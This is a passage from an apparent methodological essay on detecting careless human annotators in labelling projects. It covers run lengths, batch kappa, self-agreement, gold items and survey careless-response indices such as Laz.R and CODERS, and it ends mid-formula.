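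The Setswana campaign allows a rough version of this comparison. The students probably saw the tweets in the same order, at least early on, since they labelled many of the same ones within the same minute. If similar tweets in a row had caused the later increase in run length, the increase should have appeared in all three students' labels. It was consistent for B and C but weak and erratic for A. This is only mild evidence against that explanation, because A may have drawn the line between negative and neutral in a different place, which could have broken up runs.

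The comparison can also miss influences that everyone shares. Mathur and colleagues found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. When they averaged the scores of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12, because all the workers had seen the same order. This calculation didn't control for the quality of the later translation, so some of the gap may have arisen because better translations happened to follow high-scoring ones. Still, a shared influence would make everyone's runs look as though the content had caused them. *JABER* (2026), which concerns quality control for human and AI labels, includes a similar warning that presentation order can strengthen shared biases and produce agreement that isn't evidence of correctness.

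Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that these influences tend to cancel out in the average. The Estonian team did this, but they suspect that the different contexts caused some of the disagreement between their annotators. A project could give some labellers a shared order and the others separate ones. If a run appears only among people who saw the shared order, the order is more likely to have caused it than the items are.

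Shuffling items can change what people are judging. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), crowdworkers rated the emotion in spoken remarks, played in random order or in the order of the original recording. On average, they rated the remarks as more positive in the original order. If earlier remarks help a listener understand the next one, their influence may be part of a careful judgement.

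### What serial dependence shows about deliberation

Autopilot labelling is close to what *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) calls a slip. The labeller knows the categories but stops monitoring her work and applies whichever label comes to mind most easily. If that is the label she has just used, her slips will lengthen runs. The log alone doesn't show whether a repeated label is such a slip or a careful judgement influenced by the previous item. Even the asylum judges, whose hearings typically lasted several hours, made decisions that depended slightly on the previous case.

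But deliberation seems to weaken the dependence. In an experiment with Indian loan officers, Chen and colleagues found that those who spent longer on an application alternated less, as did those with stronger incentives to be accurate. The umpires' calls near the edge of the strike zone suggest that the previous decision also has more effect when the current case is unclear. Dependence between labels is therefore weak evidence of carelessness when the items are borderline, because even a careful person has little else to go on.

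Relying on the previous label is harder to justify when an item is easy. A team could repeat the regression using only items on which all the other labellers agreed, preferably having seen them in different orders. If someone's last label still influences her answer to a plainly positive tweet, she probably didn't read it closely. This test wouldn't detect a labeller who answers at random, because her mistakes on easy items wouldn't depend on her previous label. Only checks of her accuracy or self-agreement could detect her.

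## What falling agreement can and cannot show

A labeller who guesses at random may produce runs of ordinary length but will usually disagree with her colleagues more often, so agreement can reveal careless work that run lengths do not. But agreement is easy to misread, because it depends on the items and on at least two labellers, and some kinds of inattentive labelling raise it.

### Agreement batch by batch

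Teams often report one kappa for a whole dataset. With Randolph's version, this overall kappa is the average of the batch values, weighted by batch size, so low agreement in the final batch lowers it only slightly. The last Setswana batch had a kappa of 0.60 and lowered the overall kappa only from about 0.78 to 0.76. If the three students had chosen labels at random in that batch, the overall kappa would still have been 0.67. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report kappa for every batch.

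Pooling can be even more misleading with Cohen's kappa. Suppose two people label without reading. Each calls a random 90% of the first batch "safe" and a random 90% of the second batch "harmful". They match on 82% of items in each batch, which is the agreement expected by chance, so each batch has a kappa of 0. In the pooled data, both people use each label half the time, so chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa becomes (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

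Each batch also needs a confidence interval, because its kappa comes from a limited number of items. The bootstrap is a simple way to get one:

1. Draw 500 tweets at random from the 500 in the batch, allowing repeats, and keep each tweet's labels together.
2. Calculate kappa for this sample.
3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

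*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends bootstrap confidence intervals over formula-based ones for Fleiss' kappa, another version of kappa for several labellers. It refers readers to a program by Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), who compared such intervals in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*.

The intervals below are approximations for the Setswana batches. They assume that every disagreement was a two-to-one split.

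| Batch | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90–0.94 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.79–0.85 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.61–0.68 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.56–0.64 |

The drop between batches 4 and 5 is far too large to be due to chance, but the further drop to batch 7 could be. With batches of 50 tweets, the last interval would extend about 0.12 either side of the estimate. These intervals treat the tweets as independent. If one student labelled 200 tweets carelessly in one evening, their errors would be correlated and the real uncertainty would be greater. Resampling whole sessions instead of individual tweets would account for this.

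With three labellers, kappa is an average of three pairwise scores, and the separate scores are more informative. If only one labeller becomes careless, agreement usually falls in the two pairs that include her and holds in the third. If agreement falls equally in all three pairs, the cause is probably something that all the labellers share, such as harder items or a tiring schedule.

### Other reasons for a fall

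Agreement can fall for reasons other than fatigue, even when everybody works as carefully as before. *Exposía* (2026), a paper on assessing research proposals and peer feedback, attributes unexpectedly low agreement to rare ratings, groups of raters with different standards, and unclear rubrics or training.

Apart from fatigue, the most obvious explanation for falling agreement is that later items were harder. Suppose the Setswana students agreed on 97% of easy tweets and 60% of hard ones. The share of hard tweets would have to rise from about 9% to 78% to explain the fall in agreement from 94% in the first batch to 68% in the last. Anyone who read the two batches side by side should notice a change that large. A smaller change could still have contributed. A team can largely prevent such differences by assigning items to batches at random.

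Labellers may also come to interpret the rules differently from one another, which mostly adds disagreements between the same two labels. Each labeller would still be consistent with her own recent work.

Cohen's kappa can change with the label mix even when the number of disagreements stays the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes "yes" or "no" and agreed on 53. With 52 of those agreements on "yes" and one on "no", kappa was 0.18. Rearranging them into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this effect became noticeable once one label's share passed about 60%. A batch in which one label dominates more can therefore look like a sharp drop in quality, so there is good reason to report raw agreement and the label mix alongside any kappa.

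### When autopilot labelling raises agreement

Suppose two people check chatbot answers for harmful content. Each labels 90% of the answers "safe", and they agree on 90% of them. They both flag the same 5% as harmful, and each flags another 5% alone. Then both get tired, and each labels a random half of the answers "safe" without reading them.

Each person now flags 5% of the answers instead of 10%. They both still read only a quarter of the answers that both would have flagged, so joint flags fall from 5% to 1.25% of all answers. Each person therefore flags 3.75% alone. They disagree on 7.5% of answers, so raw agreement has risen from 0.90 to 0.925.

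The table also includes a case in which both people default on the same half of the answers, which can happen if they see the answers in the same order and both tire towards the end. Gwet's AC1 is another chance-corrected measure, and positive agreement is the share of one person's harmful flags that the other person matched, averaged over both people.

| | Both careful | Each defaults on a random half | Both default on the same half |
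|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 5% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| Flagged by at least one | 15% | 8.75% | 7.5% |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Positive agreement | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Randolph's kappa moves with raw agreement because its chance term is fixed at 0.50. Cohen's kappa falls in the second column because two people who each say "safe" 95% of the time would match on 90.5% of answers by chance. But this fall depends on the labellers being careless at different moments. When they default to "safe" on the same items, every measure of agreement holds steady or improves, and the problem shows only in the falling number of flags.

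If only one of the two annotators defaults to "no flag" on half the answers, raw agreement stays at exactly 0.90. She misses some answers that her colleague flags, but she avoids an equal number of disagreements by no longer making flags that her colleague wouldn't have matched.

In a better team, whose labellers match each other's harmful flags 80% of the time, agreement would first fall and then recover. Raw agreement would start at 0.96, drop to 0.94 when each labeller defaulted on half the answers, and return to 0.96 when each defaulted on three quarters. A manager who saw this recovery might conclude that the labellers had stopped defaulting, when they were doing it more often.

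For rare harmful content, a team should therefore track how often each person uses the rare label and how often others confirm it. If the items come in random order, a steady fall in someone's flags is a warning sign even if agreement is excellent. In the example, the share of answers that both people pass as safe rises from 85% to 91.25%, and each of the additional answers would have been flagged by at least one careful reader.

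### Choosing a kappa for a rare label

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two labellers read 989 usable examples of the phrase "rather than" in research papers. One found 91 of them annoying and the other 66, but only 19 annoyed both. Measures of their agreement on "annoying" against everything else differed widely, with Gwet's AC1 at 0.86, Cohen's kappa at 0.18 and positive agreement at 0.24. The high AC1 correctly reflects that both labellers found most examples acceptable, but it doesn't show that they seldom agreed on the rare label, which was the subject of the study.

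Researchers often respond to a low Cohen's kappa by reporting a measure that is less sensitive to the label mix. *RupeeBias* (2026) uses PABAK because nearly all the translations its validators checked were acceptable, which made Cohen's kappa "uninformative". With two validators, PABAK equals Randolph's kappa, so a validator who approves everything can help raise it if the other approves nearly everything too. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a similar objection to AC1, that it changes the model of chance and so measures something different from kappa.

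Cohen's kappa has the opposite weakness, because a low value can prove little. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters each chose "agree" for 95.0% of pairs. They matched on 90.4%, slightly below the 90.5% expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa was −0.011, while PABAK was 0.808 and AC1 was 0.894. These figures imply that both raters objected to only about one pair in 500. Agreement alone can't show whether they read carefully and noticed different faults or approved most pairs by default and objected now and then.

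The dataset keeps only pairs that both raters approved, a rule its creators call conservative regardless of the agreement statistics. That is true if the raters read each pair, but the rule gives much less protection than it seems to if they approve by default.

When one of two labellers gives every item the same label, Cohen's kappa is exactly 0, however often the two agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0 for some small checks in which one labeller always chose the dominant class. The researchers attribute them to the skewed label mix. That is reasonable, but an unbroken run of identical labels is also a reason to check the log.

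### How much of the Setswana fall copying explains

The two signals can be combined by asking how much agreement a given amount of copying would destroy. In the copying model, a rise in mean run length to 1.9 implied that a labeller repeated her last label about 15% of the time without judging the tweet. Only labellers B and C had consistently longer runs in the late Setswana batches. The calculation makes four assumptions:

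- In batch 7, B and C each copied 15% of their labels, at moments unrelated to each other, and A copied none.
- A copied label matched a colleague's judged label 38% of the time, as chance predicts from the label mix.
- When nobody copied, two students agreed as often as in batch 1, which was 93.7% of the time.
- The researchers calculated kappa with five labels.

A and B then agree at the normal rate for the 85% of tweets that B judged, and at the chance rate for the rest:

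0.85 × 0.937 + 0.15 × 0.38 ≈ 0.853

The same goes for A and C. For B and C, both judge the tweet 72.25% of the time and exactly one copies 25.5% of the time. In the remaining 2.25%, both repeat their previous labels, which agree about as often as their labels generally do:

0.7225 × 0.937 + 0.255 × 0.38 + 0.0225 × 0.79 ≈ 0.79

The average over the three pairs is 0.833, a fall of 10.4 percentage points. The actual fall from batch 1 to batch 7 was 25.7 points, so copying would explain about two fifths of it. Copying alone would have lowered kappa to 0.79, but the observed value was 0.60.

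This result depends on its assumptions, especially the one about normal agreement. The students gave many labels within a minute of each other, which suggests that they worked side by side early on. If they did, agreement in batch 1 was too high to serve as a baseline.

| Assumption changed | Fall to explain | Explained by copying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 points | 10.4 points | 41% |
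| Normal kappa of 0.82, as in batch 4 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 51% |
| Normal kappa of 0.80, as for tweets labelled between a minute and a day apart | 15.9 | 8.6 | 54% |
| Normal kappa of 0.75 | 11.9 | 7.9 | 66% |
| Four labels | 24.1 | 10.5 | 44% |
| B and C copied 5%, for a mean run length of 1.7 | 25.7 | 3.6 | 14% |

The number of labels determines how kappa converts into raw agreement. Abdulmumin and colleagues describe five labels in their methods but four in their list of limitations. They can't have used three, because the overall kappa would then correspond to about 1,730 disagreements between pairs of labellers, fewer than the 1,868 they counted for just two combinations of labels.

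If copying by B and C explained the whole fall in agreement from batch 1, each would have copied about 40% of their labels, and their runs would have averaged about 2.7 labels. The longest averages in the campaign were around 1.9. Something else must therefore have contributed, unless agreement was unusually high at first and much of the fall was a return to normal.

The calculation also doesn't establish that any copying took place. If the last batch had many more neutral tweets, runs of 1.9 could occur without copying, and the share explained by copying would be zero. The released log could be used to test the model. If the model is right, agreement between B and C should have fallen further than A's agreement with either of them, to about 79% compared with 85%. Batches 6 and 7 together contain enough tweets to detect a gap of that size. If agreement fell most in the two pairs that include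 A, then A was probably the one whose labelling changed.

### Self-agreement and hidden repeats

All of these measures compare different people, whose views may differ for good reasons. Self-agreement, which is how often a person gives the same item the same label twice, removes those differences. It also sets an upper limit on the agreement to expect between people, because two labellers with identical views who were equally inconsistent should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with herself.

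Abercrombie and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on the same texts in an experiment with 16 crowdworkers. In the anaphora task, annotators judged whether an expression refers to something.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
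| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Different people disagreed 33.3% of the time, but one person disagreed with herself 25.8% of the time. By this comparison, about three quarters of the disagreement would have remained even if everyone had held the same views. The proportion may differ for less contentious texts. Still, a team can learn little about differences of opinion from a kappa between people unless it also knows how consistent each person is.

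Abercrombie and colleagues expected few cases in which people agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels. They mention mass spamming and changes in society's values as possible causes. Shared defaults could be another. If two labellers both flag a harmful answer in the morning and both pass the same answer by habit in the evening, they agree perfectly each time, and the change is visible only when their evening labels are compared with their morning ones.

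Repeated items have to be far enough apart that the labeller doesn't remember her first answer, but after a long gap her standards may have changed for reasons unrelated to fatigue. In most of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, people labelled the second copy in the same session as the first, but in some the gap was as long as a year. Two of the papers tested the effect of the gap. In one, consistency declined steadily as the gap grew from a week to a month, and in the other, it declined as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days.

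Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) studied longer gaps between labelling sessions in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. Twenty-two people who spoke German and English labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later. The labels matched 74.5% of the time, with no clear further decline after the first two weeks.

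Half of the repeated texts were in the other language. People matched their earlier labels 76.9% of the time on these translated texts and 72.3% of the time on texts in the same language. If they had been repeating labels because they recognised the wording, they should have been less consistent on the translated texts. These results suggest that memory of the exact words had little effect after two weeks, although people could still have remembered what a text was about.

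Repeating items after two weeks can't show fatigue within one afternoon, so a team that wants to measure it has to hide repeats within the session. The antithesis study did this in each of its two batches. It took 40 items from early in each labeller's random order, gave them new identifiers and mixed them in among later items. Over the 80 repeats, one labeller matched their earlier labels 76% of the time and the other 84%, with 95% intervals of roughly 66–84% and 74–90%. On average, the labellers matched their own earlier labels more often than they matched each other (73.6%).

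The researchers found no significant drift in the changed labels among the repeats or in the rate of "annoying" over the whole labelling order. However, the labeller with lower self-agreement reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. This person labelled none of 143 examples from 2019 papers "annoying" in the first batch, and four of 100 in the second. The repeats could easily have missed such a small change.

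Their design also cannot isolate fatigue, because each repeat compares an early label with a later one, and a mismatch could come from tiredness, changed standards or the labeller's ordinary inconsistency. A better design would put some pairs entirely in the early part of the session and others entirely in the late part, with the same gap between the two labels in each pair. If late pairs matched less often than early pairs, the labeller would have become less consistent. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in self-agreement from 85% to 75% requires about 250 pairs in each part, so teams would usually have to pool several labellers.

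Rare labels can make self-agreement misleading, just as they can for agreement between people. Someone who presses "safe" every time has perfect self-agreement. A team looking for missed harmful content should therefore repeat many items that the labeller flagged earlier. In the chatbot example, if a careful labeller confirmed half of her own flags, pressing "safe" by default on half the answers would cut that to a quarter. Labellers drop some flags on a second look even when they aren't fatigued, so the team also needs an early pair for comparison.

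For preference comparisons, a repeated item can swap the two answers, so that someone who always picks the left one contradicts herself. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order in its delayed repeats, and every second rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. That is reassuring, but the standard is lenient, because someone who always chose the middle of the scale would also meet it.

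Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend a different kind of repeat, in which labellers redo a small fixed set of training items at the start of each new batch. This could detect changes in how labellers interpret the rules between batches. It is unlikely to detect fatigue, because labellers are probably freshest at the start of a batch and may soon memorise the set.

Low self-agreement doesn't always mean careless work. In two of the three Sumerian myths that Shvets studied, when the expert labelled the text again, the same label often appeared one step earlier or later. In one myth, this happened 2.5 times as often as expected by chance. Kappa counts each shift as a disagreement, even though the expert found much the same sequence in the story both times.

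### Gold items

Unlike repeats, gold items can detect a mistake that the labeller makes every time, but they take more work to prepare because someone has to establish the right answers.

Labellers may also recognise gold items that are much clearer than the rest or that appear more than once. A tired labeller might then answer those items correctly and guess on the ones around them.

In the hate speech experiment, easy attention checks revealed little. Each round included four, all clear-cut examples of hateful language. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, only 22 answered every check correctly, yet agreement was about the same when the other six were included. Since the right answer was always "hateful", someone who pressed that button every time would have passed. One person who passed gave the same label in both rounds to only 20% of the texts. Random clicking would give about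 50%, so this person may have called almost everything hateful in one round and only the clearest cases in the other.

Gold items are harder to recognise if they are a random sample of the ordinary work. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI systems that judge other systems' answers, more experienced labellers rated 210 randomly chosen answers that the main team also rated. The main team matched them 91% of the time on average. The main team could not have spotted these answers by looking at them, because the only difference was that the more experienced labellers rated them too. A team could use such a sample to look for fatigue by comparing each person's accuracy on items labelled early and late in a session.

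## What survey research knows about detecting careless answers

In a labelling project, usually nobody knows which labels came from an inattentive person, so it is hard to tell how often a detector is right. Survey researchers partly solve this problem by telling some people to answer a questionnaire carelessly, then checking which detectors identify them. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) found that the longest run of identical answers was one of the weakest detectors they tested. But other researchers doubt that people who act careless on instruction behave like people who have stopped paying attention.

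### The longstring index and its cut-offs

The longstring index is the length of a person's longest run of identical answers. Survey researchers usually flag anyone whose index passes a cut-off, which they often derive from the sample.

Skogen, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, did this with 3,285 Norwegian high-school students who answered 64 items about social media on five-point scales. For the middle half of the students, the longest run was between 5 and 9. A standard rule for outliers adds one and a half times the width of that range to its upper end:

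9 + 1.5 × (9 − 5) = 15

Students who gave 16 or more identical answers in a row counted as straightliners. This rule flagged 177 students, or 5.4%. Their median longest run was 24 answers, compared with 7 for everyone else, and their median time for the whole survey was 29 minutes, compared with 33. Long runs were more common near the end of the 64 items, as one would expect from fatigue.

The straightliners' answers also looked more reliable by the usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people answer related questions alike. For three items about sources of concern, alpha was 0.90 among straightliners and 0.64 among the others. Labellers who default to "safe" can raise agreement in much the same way.

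Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, set their cut-off two standard deviations above the mean, which came to 20.72 for a 65-item survey of Turkish students. Both rules define carelessness relative to the sample, so if half the respondents answered carelessly, the cut-off would rise and many of them would go undetected.

Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, suggest looking for answer patterns that a conscientious person could not produce. Someone in a good mood might give the same answer to every question about positive feelings. But giving the same answer throughout a personality test makes no sense if the test asks both whether the person is outgoing and whether they are reserved. This approach gives each questionnaire its own cut-off, based on its content.

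### Fourteen detectors and instructed carelessness

Goldammer and colleagues ran five experiments but set one aside because the instructions had not worked. In the first two, Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of an officer candidate and rated his personality on 60 items. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer carefully, to become careless for the last third of the items, or to answer carelessly throughout. In the two later experiments, online workers rated their own personality carefully and then rated it again, some of them carelessly.

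The researchers compared 14 indices by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four usable experiments for some of the indices and for the check items they used as a benchmark.

| Detector | Careless throughout | Careless in the last third |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run | Chance to 0.70 | Chance to 0.59 |
| Average time per item | 0.85–0.92 | Chance to 0.69 |
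| Match with other people's answers | 0.85–0.94 | 0.70–0.78 |
| Consistency across related items | 0.84–0.93 | 0.77–0.86 |
| Check items | 0.76–0.98 | 0.62–0.89 |

The check items were absurd statements, such as "I have never used a computer", or instructions to choose a particular answer. Eight absurd statements worked much better than three.

Goldammer and colleagues recommend against using the longest run at all. However, a low AUC can hide a detector that works very well on a few people. Suppose 40% of careless people straightline so blatantly that their runs are longer than any careful person's, while the other 60% have ordinary runs. The AUC is then

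0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

which equals the best result for the longest run. An AUC of 0.58, typical of the online workers who were careless in the last third, would correspond to 16% straightliners. (The shares would be higher if the other careless people had unusually short runs.) On this reading, the index did badly mainly because few people straightlined.

Combining indices improved detection. In the first experiment, a set of 12 indices detected 69% of the partly careless people at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while three absurd statements detected 35%. In some of the later experiments, the combined score was perfect. That result is probably inflated, because the researchers appear to have fitted the weights to the same people they tested them on.

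### Is instructed carelessness a fair test?

The dispute began with a 2020 study by the same researchers, which also found the longest run ineffective. In that study, one group of participants was told to give the opposite of their true answers, and another was told on alternate pages to "choose any response option". Denison and Wiernik object that neither instruction would lead people to straightline. The first even requires them to read the question, which careless respondents don't do. They argue that the study therefore couldn't show whether the longest run detects people who straightline.

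The 2024 experiments address part of this objection. The researchers told participants to finish as quickly as possible, which is close to what Denison and Wiernik had proposed, and let them choose how. The conscripts also had to avoid being caught, which would have discouraged obvious runs. The online workers had no such reason to hide their carelessness, because the researchers promised them no penalty. The longest run detected careless answers better in this group, but still much less well than the leading indices.

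The evidence is more favourable for people who became careless without being instructed to. In their survey, Ertuna and colleagues hid an instruction to select "neutral", and 126 of the 1,112 students chose something else. Those students' longest runs of identical answers averaged 15.15, compared with 9.27 for the rest. If run lengths followed a normal distribution, these averages and their spreads would give an AUC of about 0.72, only slightly above the best result with instructed carelessness.

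The check item may account for some of that difference. A student who agreed with everything else but obeyed the instruction to choose "neutral" had to break a run, while one who ignored it could continue the run. The item also does not detect students who answered "neutral" to everything.

Instructions to answer carelessly can fail. In *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research*, Biemann, Koch-Bayram and colleagues told 219 online workers to answer without effort. When later asked whether they had received such an instruction, these workers agreed no more than those who hadn't. Many of the 219 may never have read it.

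The experiments support a limited use of the longest run of identical answers. A run that no careful person could produce is good evidence of carelessness, but the absence of such a run is very weak evidence that someone answered carefully.

### Laz.R: how well each answer predicts the next

Someone who clicks 4-5-4-5 through a whole questionnaire never has a run of identical answers longer than one. Biemann and colleagues designed an index called Laz.R, short for "lazy respondents", to catch such patterns. It measures how well a person's last answer predicts the next one, using the same kind of transition counts as the method Ba and colleagues applied to crowdworkers.

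The calculation has three steps, shown here for the labels N N N P P N N N N P:

1. Count the transitions. N is followed by N five times and by P twice, while P is followed by P once and by N once.
2. Turn the counts into probabilities. After N, the next label is N with probability 5/7 and P with probability 2/7. After P, each has probability 1/2.
3. Multiply each count by its probability, add the results and divide by the number of transitions, which is nine.

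Laz.R = (5 × 5/7 + 2 × 2/7 + 1 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) / 9 ≈ 0.57

The alternating sequence N P N P N P N P N P scores 1, the maximum, because each label completely determines the next. Ten Ns in a row also score 1. Counting up and down a five-point scale, as in 1-2-3-4-5-4-3-2-1-2, scores 0.67.

Short sequences of answers score too high because they contain so few transitions that these can look predictable by chance. In the researchers' examples, random answers on a five-point scale scored over 0.4 after 20 items and about 0.27 after 50. The researchers recommend using at least 20 items.

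To validate the index, Biemann and colleagues applied it to the answers of 874,434 people who took a 50-item online personality test. The test measures five traits that should be largely independent. Among the 5% of people with the highest index scores, the average correlation between traits was 0.37, compared with 0.13 for everyone else. The lower-scoring group's correlations were also closer to those in two published studies of the same test.

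A second dataset covered the vocational interests of 135,764 people. Three pairs of opposite interests had correlations between −0.04 and 0.04 in the group with lower Laz.R scores, but between 0.47 and 0.60 among the top 5%. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than the personality test result, because only the personality test had reverse-worded items, which give an honest person less reason to repeat one answer. On the vocational questionnaire, someone who would honestly enjoy nearly every job listed gets a high Laz.R score and also raises those correlations.

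The researchers also compared the indices on made-up answer patterns. Laz.R ranked 5-1-5-1, 4-5-4-5 and counting up and down among the most suspicious 1% of answers, while the longest-run index ranked all three as the least suspicious. Few people in the real data kept to one pattern throughout the personality test. Only 66 counted up and down the whole way, and 341 chose the lowest answer every time. More often, people followed a pattern for part of the test or switched between patterns.

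Like other methods based on the order of answers, Laz.R misses random clicking, so the researchers recommend pairing it with an index of inconsistency.

The cut-off is the bend where scores, sorted from highest to lowest, stop dropping steeply and level off. An algorithm called kneedle finds it. This method flagged 6.4% of people in the personality data, 14.9% in the vocational data and 18.3% in a long, tedious survey designed to provoke carelessness. The cut-off adapts to the sample better than a fixed percentage does. But a sorted list of ordinary scores usually has a bend too, so the method is likely to flag some people even when everyone is careful.

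### CODERS: finding where attention stops

Laz.R and the longest run give each person a single score, which doesn't show when the carelessness began. In *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023), Welz and Alfons present CODERS, a method that tracks two measures through the questionnaire to find the item at which a person stopped paying attention.

The first measures inconsistency. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses each person's answers into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the answers from them. It learns how answers normally fit together, so it reconstructs careful answers well and random ones badly. For each item, the error is

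error = [(answer − reconstruction) / (number of options − 1)]²

The second measures repetition. Each answer receives the length of the longest repeating stretch it belongs to, or 1 if it belongs to none. The repeated unit can be a single answer (an ordinary run), a pair such as 1-2 or a longer sequence. For example, if only pairs count, 1-2-1-2-1-4-3-5-4-5-4 becomes 4-4-4-4-1-1-1-4-4-4-4.

CODERS then compares the averages of both measures before and after every item. It marks the item with the largest difference as the change point if that difference exceeds a critical value. Using both measures matters because a person who starts clicking at random gives inconsistent answers without repeating them, while a straightliner repeats the same answer.

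Welz and Alfons tested CODERS on simulated answers from 500 people to a 300-item personality test. Some of the simulated people became careless between a tenth and nine tenths of the way through and stayed careless. CODERS missed 18–26% of them, depending on how strictly it tested for a change. When it did detect a change, its estimate of where the carelessness began was off by two or three items on average.

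The method also raised few false alarms. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged about 3% of careful people even when 60% of the sample was careless, so the nominal rate is only approximate when carelessness is common.

Accuracy varied widely with the kind of carelessness. CODERS detected straightlining and repeated patterns almost perfectly, but it missed more than half of the people who began to answer at random, and about three quarters of those who began in the first half of the questionnaire. It also rarely detected people who chose randomly among the three middle options, because their answers look much like ordinary ones.

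The researchers then applied CODERS to about 21,000 real responses to a 300-item personality test. The responses were collected for a 2005 study by Johnson, who had already removed the worst straightliners. CODERS flagged 181 people at its strictest setting, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 856 at 1%. False alarms would account for about 20 of the 181 and 210 of the 856, so most of the detected changes were probably real.

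A real change in someone's answers isn't necessarily the onset of fatigue. One person's answers were erratic for the first 62 items and then became consistent, as if they had begun carelessly and then started paying attention. Another repeated 5-5-3-3-3 through the first half and then switched to similar patterns. Welz and Alfons consider most of the flagged cases typical of people who paid attention at first and later stopped, but they had no independent record of anyone's attention.

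The average change point was near item 145, about halfway through the test. Change points spread evenly over it would have nearly the same average, so the average doesn't show that people tire after 145 questions.

### Response time

Response time can reveal carelessness whatever the pattern of answers, because people who straightline and people who click at random both save time by not reading. In experiments by Goldammer and colleagues, average response time was one of the best detectors of people who were careless throughout. It did much worse when people were careless for only a third of the items, because an average over the whole questionnaire dilutes a short burst of fast answers.

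Researchers usually flag anyone who answers in less than a minimum time. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2021) reports that they choose this minimum by an educated guess or by inspecting a chart of the times. Neither method fully separates careful people from careless ones, because some careful people are quick and some careless people are slow.

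A common check for careless answers flags people who spend less than two seconds per item. Biemann and colleagues tested this cutoff on people who had given the same answer to every item. It flagged 80.3% of the 1,672 such people in the personality data, but only 46.4% of the 388 in the vocational data. Some of the others may have been distracted between clicks, and a few may have answered honestly.

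Ulitzsch and colleagues avoid setting a fixed minimum response time by adapting a model of rapid guessing in school tests. In the original model, the time for a genuine attempt depends on how fast the person works and how long the question takes. The time for a guess depends on neither and tends to be shorter. Because the model estimates how likely each answer is to be a guess, it allows for a person being attentive on one question and careless on the next. This suits labelling, where a lapse may last only a few minutes.

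Labelling times also need to be judged against what is normal for the task and the person. The workers who answered yes-or-no questions about street scenes averaged 0.9 seconds per answer and mostly agreed with one another, so a two-second minimum would flag much of their good work. Goldammer and colleagues suggest standardising times within each person, which would help with differences between people but not with the effects of practice or item length. Without such adjustments, speed may be of little use, as in the Setswana campaign.

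### Applying the survey methods to labelling

Survey researchers have to infer carelessness from contradictions within one person's answers, because nobody else is expected to answer a personality questionnaire the same way. In labelling, several people often judge the same item, so a mismatch with colleagues is a more direct sign of carelessness.

The survey experiments give some reason to prefer the match with other people's answers to run length as a sign of carelessness. The match had an AUC of at least 0.85 for people who were careless throughout, while the AUC for the longest run never exceeded 0.70. However, Goldammer and colleagues calculated what was normal from people they knew were answering carefully. A labelling team may have only two colleagues to compare someone with, and they may be tired too.

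Welz and Alfons designed CODERS to accept any measure taken item by item, so it could use a labeller's disagreements in place of the autoencoder's errors. If items appear in random order, a team could search for a point at which a labeller's disagreements and repetitions both increase.

Cut-offs based on run length transfer badly from surveys to labelling because labelling tasks often have one dominant label, so careful annotators can also produce long runs. Survey designers can prevent such runs by mixing topics and reversing the wording of some questions, but a moderation team can't change the comments it has to label. The table applies the Norwegian cut-off of 16 to batches of 500 items in random order, using the chance formula for long runs.

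| Label mix | Expected runs of 16 or more from a careful labeller |
|---|---|
| Setswana tweets (43% / 42% / 15%) | Fewer than 0.001 |
| 80% / 20% | About 3 |
| 95% / 5% | About 11 |

The same cut-off would flag almost nobody in the first task and almost everybody in the last. Deriving a new cut-off from the labellers' own runs wouldn't work well either, because three labellers are too few to identify outliers.

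Laz.R has the same problem. If a careful labeller's next label doesn't depend on her last one, her score in a long batch is close to Σ*p*², the chance that two neighbouring labels match. That is 0.38 for the Setswana mix but 0.905 for a 95% / 5% mix. In the simple copying model, where a labeller repeats her last label a share *s* of the time, the score becomes

Laz.R ≈ Σ*p*² + *s*²(1 − Σ*p*²)

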